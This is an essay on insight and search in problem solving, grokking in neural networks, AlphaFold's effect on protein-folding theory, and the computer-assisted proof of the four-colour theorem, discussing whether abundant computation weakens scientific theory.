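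The results are evidence against the idea that people solve insight problems by tracking their progress toward the goal, but not against search in general. A brute-force search with no sign of partial success would produce the same sudden pattern that Metcalfe and Wiebe found. For example, the thief in the first section, who tries the settings of a silent lock one by one, has no more sign of being close after 5,000 failures than after five, until the lock opens.

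They proposed using this pattern to define insight. That would have been an improvement, because researchers had mostly been choosing insight problems by reputation. But it defines insight by a feeling, and Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, found that people can solve both supposed insight problems and ordinary ones either with that feeling or by working consciously through each step.

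### Sudden jumps in neural networks

Artificial neural networks can also improve suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues described the best-known case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. One network, trained on half of a table, got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. For most of that time it seemed to have memorised the answers without learning the rule, and then its accuracy on new examples rose sharply.

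In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked inside a network whose accuracy at addition had jumped suddenly. The network had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by rotation. The parts that did this had developed gradually, well before the jump that could be mistaken for an insight. The jump came when the network lost what was left of its memorised answers.

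A jump can also come from how researchers measure success. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and a learner steadily becomes more reliable at each one.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who recorded only complete solutions would see almost none for a long time and then a steep rise, even though no single step improved suddenly.

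The same curve can come from a lock that gives no sign of progress until it opens, from hidden gradual learning, or from a strict test. A person's flat warmth ratings could also hide unnoticed progress, but the networks' behaviour isn't evidence that they do. The network needed a huge number of small adjustments, each driven by training examples, whereas someone looking at the checkerboard gets no new data between being stuck and seeing the answer, and can usually explain the answer straight away.

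### Matchstick arithmetic

A better test of restructuring is whether it can predict which puzzles people find hard, and why. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) ran this test in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, using false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make the equation true by moving one stick.

Knoblich and colleagues proposed that two habits make these problems hard to solve. People apply the constraints of ordinary arithmetic, such as not turning a plus into a minus. They also see familiar shapes as single units, or chunks. VII is easy to split because it visibly contains V, I and I, but X is harder because its two sticks mean nothing separately. The theory predicts that a problem will be harder if its solution breaks a more basic constraint or a tighter chunk.

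Twenty students in Hamburg solved one set of problems and then a second set of the same types, with five minutes for each problem.

| Example from the first set | Solution | What changes | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | two numerals | 40 s | 33 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | X becomes V | 140 s | 42 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | plus becomes minus | 155 s | 38 s |
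| III = III + III | III = III = III | plus becomes equals | 300 s | 10 s |

The median of 300 seconds means that at least half of the students failed to solve the last type in time. In a second experiment, 38 other people worked on new examples, and the four types ranked in the same order.

The size of the search space cannot explain these differences. Every solution takes one move, and III = III + III contains only 13 sticks, each of which can go in a few places. A computer could try all the moves in an instant. Knoblich and colleagues accept that their participants probably tried one move after another until something worked, but they object that trial and error alone does not predict which moves people will think of last.

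The second set of problems supports their theory less clearly. They expected that a constraint, once relaxed, would stay relaxed, and the differences between the types did disappear. But the experimenters told students the solution whenever time ran out, so much of the improvement on the last type could come from having seen the trick. Some students may also have thought of III = III = III at first and rejected it as an improper equation.

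Simon could accept most of this. In his terms, what the students had learned in school led them to search too small a space, or to search it in an unhelpful order. But he would still have to explain how they came to search differently.

### Are sudden answers more often right?

Answers that come by sudden insight are correct more often than answers reached by analysis, which suggests that insight is more than a pleasant feeling attached to ordinary guesses. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) tested more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle. One kind gives three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). After each answer, people reported whether it had come by insight or by analysis. On these puzzles, 63 percent of the insight answers were correct, compared with 38 percent of the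 analytic ones. The figures were 38 and 19 percent for the second kind of puzzle, and 63 and 34 percent for the third. The effect sizes (*d*) ranged from 0.66 to 0.87, which psychologists usually regard as medium to large.

Insight answers may score better than analytic ones partly because the analytic answers include more guesses, an explanation that needs no special process. A person who works step by step and runs short of time can still offer a half-finished guess, whereas someone waiting for an insight has nothing to offer until it comes. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (2018) reports that Carola Salvi and colleagues suggested this after finding the same effect with anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented drawings.

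The feeling is also unreliable in individual cases. *What about False Insights?* (2017) found that wrong solutions produced Aha! experiences too, though weaker ones. Wrong solutions were more strongly associated with surprise, and correct ones with relief. A scientist who feels certain after a sudden insight therefore has some evidence of being right, but still has to check the solution.

People also tend to remember solutions better if they came with an Aha!, and the review *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (2026) lists this among the main evidence that the feeling reflects real restructuring. The argument is that a solver who has reorganised the problem understands it better and so remembers the answer. But people also tend to remember events that please or surprise them, whether or not they understood anything new.

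### What brain imaging adds

A more direct approach is to look for the change of representation in the brain. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, scanned 31 people while they looked at Mooney images, which are photographs of everyday objects, such as a dog or a snail, reduced to black and white patches. The patches look meaningless at first, and then the object may suddenly appear. After each answer, participants rated how sudden it was, how certain they felt and how pleased they were, and the sum of these ratings was the measure of insight.

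Becker and colleagues compared activity patterns in visual areas half a second after the picture appeared with those when the person pressed a button to report a solution. In two of the six areas they examined, the pattern changed more when the insight was stronger. To test whether the new pattern was related to the object, they used two artificial networks, one trained on images and one on text, to estimate how alike any two of the objects were. In the same two areas, the similarities between brain patterns matched these estimates better after the solution than before, so the activity for a hidden dog, for example, had become a little more like the activity for similar things. This improvement was larger when the insight was stronger.

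These effects were very small. A one-standard-deviation increase in insight was associated with an extra change in the pattern of only 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations, and the match with the two networks improved by about 0.06. Insight was more clearly related to activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion (0.18), and in the front part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory (0.13). Five days later, the odds of remembering a correctly solved picture were about twice as high after strong insight as after weak insight. Larger pattern changes in the two visual areas were also associated with better memory.

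The study is good evidence that the brain's representation of the picture changes when people report an insight. It is much weaker evidence against Simon, who thought insight was the recognition of something familiar, because the typical correct solution took 3.5 seconds and consisted of recognising a familiar object. Any process that ends with someone knowing that the blots are a dog should have a detectable effect in the brain areas that represent dogs. Becker and colleagues did find that people who reported strong insight on the pictures also tended to report it on anagrams (a correlation of 0.63), but this could be because some people give high ratings more readily than others.

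### Searching for a new representation

Kaplan and Simon (1990) proposed that a stuck solver searches for a better representation of the problem in the same way as for a better move. The search therefore takes place in two spaces. In the lower space, the solver looks for a way to place the dominoes. In the upper space, the solver looks for a way to represent the problem, and each representation has its own lower space. If the current representation keeps failing, the solver returns to the upper space to look for another.

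They tested the idea on the checkerboard. One participant, a graduate student in chemical engineering, spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. For the main experiment they made four versions of the board, with squares that were blank, coloured, marked with the words "black" and "pink", or marked "bread" and "butter". The last version makes it especially hard to overlook that the squares come in pairs. People generally did better on the boards that made the pairing more obvious.

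According to the account of the results in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* (Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich, 1995), people who solved the puzzle quickly had usually noticed sooner that a domino covers two different kinds of square, while the missing corners are of the same kind. They also noticed more features that stayed constant from one attempt to the next. One such feature is that whenever someone places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are the same colour. Noticing this gives a person a reason to think about colour, so an unsuccessful search in the lower space can guide the search in the upper one.

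Kaplan and Simon relied heavily on what people said while they worked, which may be a weakness. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found in four experiments that people did worse on insight problems when they put their strategies into words. A record of what people say may therefore miss the important step, and speaking may even prevent it.

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle (2001) explained the nine-dot problem as search, without assuming a mental block about the edge of the square. In their model, people draw whichever line crosses off the most dots, then check whether they are crossing off enough to finish in four lines. With nine dots and four lines, each line must cross off 2.25 dots on average. A line along the top of the square crosses off three. Six dots and three lines remain, so each remaining line must cross off two. Lines along the right side and the bottom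 each do so. The puzzle is hard because this wrong approach seems to work until the fourth line, when two dots remain and no line from the last corner reaches both.

This model predicts that if the experimenter draws the first line, a line inside the square should help more than one that extends beyond it, provided the inside line makes the solver fall behind schedule sooner. This is surprising because the line that extends beyond the square reveals the trick. A diagonal from 1 to 9, for example, crosses off three dots, and a line down the right side then crosses off two more. The third line must also cross off two, but any line that stays within the square crosses off at most one. The solver therefore has a reason to look for something new one line earlier than usual. In the experiments, people did solve the puzzle more often with the inside line. This is some of the best evidence for the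 search account, because the simplest version of the mental-block theory predicts the opposite.

Ormerod and colleagues later turned the model into a program. When no line keeps up with the schedule, the program compares the lines it has drawn, detects regularities such as the spacing between dots, and tries extending a line by one more space. Like people, it solved the puzzle in fewer than 5 percent of its runs, and it often went back inside the square after trying a line outside. It easily solved a 13-dot version, in which extra dots mark the turning points. However, its programmers supplied the initial representation, as BACON's had, and chose the kinds of regularity it could detect.

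### Chess and recognition

Simon's other explanation of insight comes from chess. In experiments published in 1973, William Chase and Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters evidently see familiar groups of pieces where beginners see individual pieces.

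Simon thought that these stored patterns also explain intuition. A chess master glances at a position and a good move comes to mind, much as a friend's name comes to mind when we see their face. The master can't explain how this happened, just as people can't explain how they recognise a face.

This is a convincing account of why experts have good hunches, but it fits the Aha! experience less well. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) gave the mutilated checkerboard problem to chess experts, who know the colours of the squares extremely well. The experts solved it more often than other people but had weaker Aha! experiences. If the Aha! were just the feeling of recognition, people with the right patterns in memory should have it at least as strongly. The experience seems to depend more on how far the solution is from the solver's first view of the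 problem.

### Does "search" still exclude anything?

The search and representational-change accounts of insight are closer than they were. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* (2016) labels Kaplan and Simon's position "nothing special", and that position now includes an account of how people change representations. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* (2023) describes Ohlsson's theory of representational change as an extension of Simon's theory of search. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, a study of 168 people, combined search and representational change in one model. Ormerod and colleagues report that most researchers now consider both prior knowledge and search strategy necessary to explain insight.

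Perhaps they agree so easily because "search" has become too broad. Wolf and colleagues argue that Kaplan and Simon's theory is compatible with every possible observation. Whatever a solver does, a researcher can describe it as a search among representations, adding another rule of thumb if necessary. Even a theory in which people never change their representation would count as a search through a space with one member. They contrast this with J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, which predicted that alpha particles would pass almost straight through matter. Physicists had to give the model up after some of the particles bounced back in 1909.

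Wolf and colleagues are right about the general claim that insight is search, but too critical of the research that came out of it. They say that psychologists could have discovered the importance of constant features without mentioning search spaces. That is fair for the checkerboard but less fair for the nine-dot model, which was published later. The model's prediction about the first line depends on the details of the search, in which people prefer the line with the most dots and keep count of what remains. If the line outside the square had helped more, that would have been evidence against the model.

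If search means producing candidates and judging them in some order, so that solving takes longer when the right one comes later, a chess master who sees the right move at once is not searching. Recognition and search are then different explanations of insight. Simon could combine them by saying that people search until they come across a cue they recognise. This is a good description of the checkerboard problem, where a solver may fail many times before noticing that the two leftover squares have the same colour.

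Both accounts still leave something important unexplained. Repeated failure might lead people to relax a constraint, but that doesn't explain why they relax that constraint rather than another. Knoblich and colleagues made progress on this by predicting which constraints people relax first, but only for matchstick arithmetic. The search account still needs to explain where the candidate representations come from. Kaplan and Simon wrote that people have no means of generating all possible representations, so something must produce the few that they try.

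Memory can supply most of what the solver needs in these puzzles. Everyone who has seen a chessboard knows that the colours alternate, and everyone knows that a line can continue past a dot. A scientist, however, may need a concept that nobody has yet. Searching memory can provide one only if the search can also build new ideas out of old ones. BACON did this on a small scale, with help from its programmers, when it arrived at the concept of mass.

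## Protein folding: accurate prediction and the demand for theory

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Since 2020, an AI system called AlphaFold has been able to predict most of these shapes from the order of the amino acids, but without a new theory of folding. Proteins are therefore a good test of the claim that abundant computing weakens theory, because biologists who can look up a protein's shape may have less reason to ask how it arises. This claim is the counterpart of the arguments about scarce computing in Newton's case.

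### A chain that cannot try every shape

In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded an enzyme with chemicals. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme refolded and worked again, so the information needed for its shape had to be in its amino acid chain. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces the prediction problem to this experiment and notes important exceptions to the rule that the chain determines the shape.

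The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that the chain can't find its shape by trying them all. For 150 amino acids he estimated 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, which is what 300 rotating bonds with ten settings each would give. A more cautious version, now common in textbooks, assumes 100 links with only three settings each:

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes

Trying every possible shape at ten trillion a second, roughly the rate at which atoms in a molecule vibrate, would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Many real proteins of this size fold in less than a second.

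Levinthal concluded that something must guide the chain. If each link stayed put once it reached the right setting, as in the first section's example of a lock with clicking dials, 300 trials would be enough. Real links don't lock into place, but in 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that a small energy penalty for each wrong setting is enough to guide the chain to its folded shape in a realistic time.

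Theorists developed this into a picture of folding as movement down a rough funnel, where height represents energy. The many unfolded shapes are at the wide top and the folded one is at the bottom, so different copies of a chain can take different routes and still reach the same folded shape. In 1998 Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker found that small proteins fold faster if the amino acids that touch in the final shape are also near each other along the chain. This makes sense without any calculation, because two distant parts of a floppy chain take longer to meet.

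Predicting a protein's final shape and explaining how the chain reaches it are different tasks, because the final shape doesn't show the order in which the parts of the chain folded.

### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that other people had measured, much as Kepler worked from Tycho's observations. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the number of unique structures in the public archive at around 130,000, collected since the 1970s. Solving one can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, so the collection represents roughly $13 billion of laboratory work.

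The other main source of information is evolution. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a protein has a positive charge and touches the 75th, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes the 20th negative, the two repel each other and the protein may unfold, unless the 75th becomes positive. Among thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. This suggests that they touch, even though they are 55 places apart on the chain.

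AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, works roughly as follows:

1. Search databases for related sequences from other organisms and line them up position by position. If anyone has measured the structure of a similar protein, add that too.
2. Set up a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, to hold information about how the two lie relative to each other.
3. Pass information back and forth between the aligned sequences and the table. The network's design encourages consistent geometry. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
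4. Place the amino acids in space, feed the result back in and repeat a few times.
5. Give each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

During training, a computer adjusted tens of millions of numbers in the network to bring its predictions closer to the measured structures. This was a search through possible networks, which DeepMind's researchers guided by deciding what input the network would receive, building in some geometry and defining what counted as an error. They did not have to tell the network which patterns of mutation to look for.

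AlphaFold2 became widely known through the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet published. One of its main scores averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. A score of about 90 is comparable to experimental accuracy. In 2020, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest group of proteins. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best group's was nearly three times as large.

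### Where prediction stands in 2026

Prediction for single proteins has little room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, on the 2024 contest, reports that the entrants missed no target's overall fold. The public AlphaFold database now holds more than 260 million predictions, according to Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. In the summer of 2026, news broke that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. CASP co-founder John Moult was not surprised. He told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company had picked a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded, and "they did it".

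Harder problems remain. CASP (2026) describes enormous jumps in accuracy for single proteins in 2020 and for protein complexes in 2022, followed by signs of a plateau in 2024. It lists antibodies bound to their targets as a major area of failure, and names RNA, drug molecules bound to proteins, and proteins that switch between several shapes as other difficulties. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also count the effects of mutations among the unsolved problems.

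The 2026 results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their candidate structures. This adds more search on top of learned prediction, but again no theory of folding. First place shows only that the team did better than the others, not that immune complexes are now easy to predict.

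### Did the models learn the physics of folding?

A program could predict protein shapes well because it has captured the forces between atoms, or because it has learned which sequences go with which shapes. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether eight programs, including AlphaFold2, had learned the physics. They compared the series of intermediate shapes that each program produced with experimental evidence of how real proteins fold. The intermediate shapes contained some information about the real pathway, but a trivial classifier that ignored the sequence and used features such as chain length predicted the pathways better.

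This is good evidence that predicting a protein's final shape does not by itself explain how the protein folds. It is weaker evidence about the forces, because nobody designed the programs' intermediate steps to imitate a real chain. A program could encode which final shapes are stable and still reach them by a route that a real chain would not take.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found some support for that possibility, also in 2022. They gave AlphaFold2 candidate structures for a protein but no related sequences, and its confidence scores were very good at ranking the candidates by accuracy. They proposed that the network has learned something like an energy function, which measures how good a shape is, and that it needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. If so, the evolutionary information in those sequences solves Levinthal's problem for AlphaFold by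 narrowing the search.

What the network has learned seems to apply poorly to damaged proteins. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested four programs, including AlphaFold3, that predict how a protein binds another molecule. One test used an enzyme that holds ATP, the cell's main fuel, partly through positive charges that attract ATP's negative ones. The researchers replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP with glycine, which has almost nothing to hold it with. The programs often still placed the ATP in the same pocket. But these programs have to place the molecule somewhere and cannot predict that it would stay unbound, though they could report low confidence.

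*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a similar problem with the shape of the protein itself. The programs predict almost the same shape even after mutations that should disrupt it. A likely reason is that their training data contain almost no proteins that fail to fold. Evolution usually eliminates such proteins, and experimenters can't measure a structure that does not form.

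Some of AlphaFold's failures have explanations. According to *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, AlphaFold2 is less accurate when the two proteins in a complex have not evolved together. An antibody and a virus have no long shared history of matching mutations. Low confidence scores are also informative, because many of the regions that receive them have no fixed shape.

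Other failures are harder to learn from. When AlphaFold3 gets a drug molecule wrong, the cause may be too few similar examples, a memorised structure or a force that the network has never represented, and the prediction doesn't show which. By contrast, astronomers could trace the errors in Uranus's predicted path to a missing planet because they trusted the law of gravity.

### What happened to folding theory

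In 2021 *Protein folding*, a critical article on the field, observed that the successful methods in blind prediction contests, including DeepMind's, relied on pattern recognition. None used a theory of folding based on statistical thermodynamics. Theorists have continued to work separately. The same article describes how the physicist Jayanth Banavar and colleagues derived the building blocks of protein structure from first principles, without relying on sequences, adjustable parameters or AlphaFold.

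Predictions have helped theory in a more modest way. Many models of folding take the final shape as an input and calculate the likely route to it. In 2023 Koji Ooka and Munehito Arai published such a model, which reproduced the order in which parts of several well-studied proteins fold. Before AlphaFold, researchers could apply such models only to proteins with measured structures and their close relatives. Now they have a usable predicted structure for most proteins, and can look for regularities like the one from 1998 across far more of them.

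This applies existing ideas more widely. On new ideas, *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis*, a 2025 review, says only that scientists "might extract new principles of protein folding" as they learn to interpret the AI models. A theory can take longer than five years to appear, as Clairaut's work on the Moon's apogee shows. So far, though, AlphaFold has helped biologists who use structures much more than those who want to explain them.

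### The epicycle argument

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that easy prediction may harm theory. They report that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collected, stayed constant or slowed. They think AI will widen this gap, partly because it lets researchers predict outcomes without proposing a hypothesis about the cause.

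Their main comparison is with astronomy. By their account, Ptolemy's followers added another small circle, or epicycle, whenever a prediction failed, which made the predictions very good but left the theory wrong. The Sun-centred model was only about as accurate, so replacing the old theory took a theoretical advance. AI could produce the equivalent of epicycles in every field and keep flawed theories in use for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan made the same point to two US senators in their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), which warned that high accuracy can create an illusion of understanding.

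The history is less certain than they suggest. Historians have found little evidence that astronomers kept adding epicycles, and Copernicus used epicycles too. But the comparison is mathematically sound. Enough epicycles can reproduce practically any path, so a model that is free to add them will never clearly fail. A neural network trained on Tycho's observations could have fit them without the small error that made Kepler give up the circle, and he would have had no discrepancy to explain.

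AlphaFold fits the argument poorly because it did not rescue a flawed theory. The funnel picture already existed, and AlphaFold neither relied on it nor contradicted it. The more realistic danger in biology is that people lose interest in a question once they can get by without the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from mathematics. William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that others left the field even though many interesting questions remained. They left partly because his proofs were hard to follow and partly because mathematicians get credit for proving new theorems, not for understanding old ones.

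One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay discusses AI like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it argues against were talking about very different future systems. The objection is stronger now that *AI-Newton* can find concepts and general laws, though only in simulated experiments. The essay's argument is about one way of using AI, and it would not apply to AI that looks for explanations.

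A historical reply is that computing has also created demand for theory. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Georgescu describes an experiment that Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou ran on an early computer at Los Alamos in 1953. They simulated a chain of masses joined by springs whose pull was not quite proportional to their stretch, and expected the energy to spread out evenly. Instead, the energy spread and then returned to where it had started. Attempts to understand this later contributed to chaos theory and to the discovery of solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel. The result was surprising only because the four had a theory that predicted something else. Someone who only wanted to know how the chain would move would have had the answer from the simulation and no reason to investigate further.

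### Numbers and insight in quantum chemistry

Chemists have had a version of this argument since the first useful computers. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. As computers began to solve them approximately, some chemists worried that they were getting numbers without understanding. Charles Coulson asked for "insight, not numbers". In 1965 Robert Mulliken, a main developer of molecular orbital theory, said that "the more accurate the calculations became the more the concepts tended to vanish".

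A very accurate calculation of a molecule describes all its electrons at once, and the bonds that chemists draw as lines are hard to find in it. Chemists kept using such concepts anyway. In the same year as Mulliken's remark, Robert Woodward and Roald Hoffmann published rules, based on the symmetry of orbitals, for whether heat or light will close certain chains of atoms into a ring. Hoffmann had been running rough computer calculations, but applying the rules takes only a pencil sketch. In 2019, a group led by Frank Neese answered Coulson by calling for insight *and* numbers in the title of a paper. In 2020, Hoffmann and Jean-Paul Malrieu were still writing about the tension between simulation and understanding.

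Quantum chemistry suggests that scientists need not give up concepts when numbers are plentiful, at least while they still value and teach those concepts. The parallel with proteins is imperfect because AlphaFold's predictions come from examples rather than from a theory, so researchers can't trace a puzzling result back to an equation as quantum chemists can.

### Does AI narrow the range of research?

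*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the largest study of how AI affects science as a whole. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified research that used AI from titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

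Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's average position to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI research than for non-AI research. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The range of topics seems to be narrower because AI research concentrates where data are plentiful.

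The career effects are large, but the study can't fully establish that AI caused them, as its authors acknowledge. The narrowing is small and harder to interpret. The study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Papers that share a method also share some vocabulary, which could bring them closer together in the model's space even when their subjects differ. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that AI makes it easier to search near existing knowledge and may discourage searching farther away, and concludes that the net effect on creativity is unclear.

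Even if the narrowing is real, it would not mean less theory, because the metric measures how far apart the topics of papers are, not whether the papers explain anything. A successful theory can itself narrow a field. After Newton, many of the best mathematicians in Europe worked on the same few problems about the Moon, Jupiter and Saturn because they had a theory worth testing. A field can also spread to new topics without gaining a theory.

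AlphaFold2 appears to have shifted experimental work toward unfamiliar protein families. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 experimental structures. Before AlphaFold2, the share of structures from unfamiliar families was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after its release in 2021, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold. This suggests that AlphaFold contributed to the shift, but researchers working on proteins with no known structure have the most reason to cite it, whether or not it influenced their choice of protein.

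Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from Hao's result to where a tool helps most. If a tool raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent on a familiar protein and from 5 to 15 percent on an unfamiliar one, the first chance grows by a fifth and the second triples, so unfamiliar proteins become relatively more attractive. A tool that helps mostly where data are already plentiful has the opposite effect. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) similarly distinguishes systems built for a specific scientific problem, like AlphaFold, from the general adoption of AI by researchers under pressure to publish.

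Hill and Stein make a better comparison, between proteins that already had a measured structure in 2021 and proteins that did not. AlphaFold gave biologists little new information about the first group and a great deal about the second. Basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the first. Experimenters kept measuring structures at almost the same rate as before, often starting from a prediction.

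Early-stage drug research on the newly predicted proteins showed no similar rise, at least in published data from the first three years. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists need to do more basic research on these proteins before they can use the structures to find drugs.

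## The four-colour theorem: a proof by checking cases

Mathematicians argued about answers without explanations long before biologists did. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Each region must be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a point don't count as neighbours. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check cases that nobody could realistically have checked by hand.

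There are infinitely many maps, so brute force alone could not have proved the theorem, as *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) points out. Mathematicians first had to turn it into a finite problem, and that took most of a century.

### How the problem became finite

The first step is to replace each region with a dot and join two dots with a line if their regions are neighbours. The lines can be drawn without crossing. Extra lines can only make the colouring harder, so it is enough to consider networks in which the lines form triangles everywhere. If a dot with *d* neighbours scores 6 − *d*, Euler's formula implies that the scores in such a network add up to 12. At least one dot must therefore have a positive score, which means it has five neighbours or fewer.

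Alfred Kempe used this fact in 1879. He supposed that some networks need five colours, and took the smallest of them. If a dot with at most five neighbours is removed, four colours are enough for the rest. If the dot had three neighbours, a colour is left over for it. If it had four, they may be red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. Kempe then looked at every chain of red and blue dots that starts at the red neighbour. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along all of them frees red for the missing dot. If one does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, because lines can't cross, so swapping green and yellow along the chains from the green neighbour frees green instead. In both cases, four colours are enough for the whole network, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

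For a dot with five neighbours, Kempe relied on two swaps at once. Eleven years later Percy Heawood showed that they can interfere with each other. Kempe's method still proves that five colours are enough.

Later mathematicians kept Kempe's plan but looked at clusters of dots, called configurations. A configuration is *reducible* if it cannot occur in the smallest network that needs five colours. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every network that could be this smallest one contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations would therefore prove the theorem.

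To show that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians treat the scores as electric charges and move them around, a method called discharging. A simple example shows that if every dot has at least five neighbours, some dot with exactly five is next to a dot with five or six. Suppose this is false. Then every dot next to a five-neighbour dot has at least seven neighbours. Each five-neighbour dot starts with a charge of 1, and we move a fifth of this charge to each of its neighbours, which leaves it with 0. A dot with seven neighbours starts at −1. Its neighbours form a ring in which no two five-neighbour dots are adjacent, so it receives at most three fifths and stays negative. Dots with more neighbours end lower still, and those with six stay at 0. The total is then at most 0, which is impossible because moving charges around leaves the total at 12.

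According to *Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024), Wernicke pioneered this technique in the early 1900s and Heinrich Heesch made it systematic in the 1960s. Heesch also conjectured that it would settle the four-colour problem. The remaining task was to find a suitable set, and nobody knew whether one of manageable size existed.

### The 1976 proof and its successors

Appel and Haken's set had nearly 1,500 configurations (published counts range from 1,476 to 1,482). A computer showed that each one was reducible by going through the possible colourings of the ring of dots around it. Roughly, each colouring had to extend to the dots inside, or swaps like Kempe's had to turn it into one that did. A ring of 14 dots has almost 200,000 colourings, even if we ignore which colour is which. The computer work took about 1,200 hours. The argument that the set was unavoidable used 487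 rules for moving charge, and people had to check it by hand.

Few people checked Appel and Haken's proof. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes their description of it as 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages of diagrams and 400 pages of microfiche. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem*, explain that they tried to read the proof in 1993 and soon gave up. They spent a year making their own, which used 633 configurations and 32 rules. They wrote the part that Appel and Haken had left to be checked by hand in a form that a computer could verify in minutes.

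This did not satisfy everyone, because readers still had to trust the programs. Zach (2005) reported in *Four Color Theorem Verified in Coq* that Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research had checked a recent version of the proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. After that there was little reason to doubt the theorem, though the proof still depended on hundreds of separate cases.

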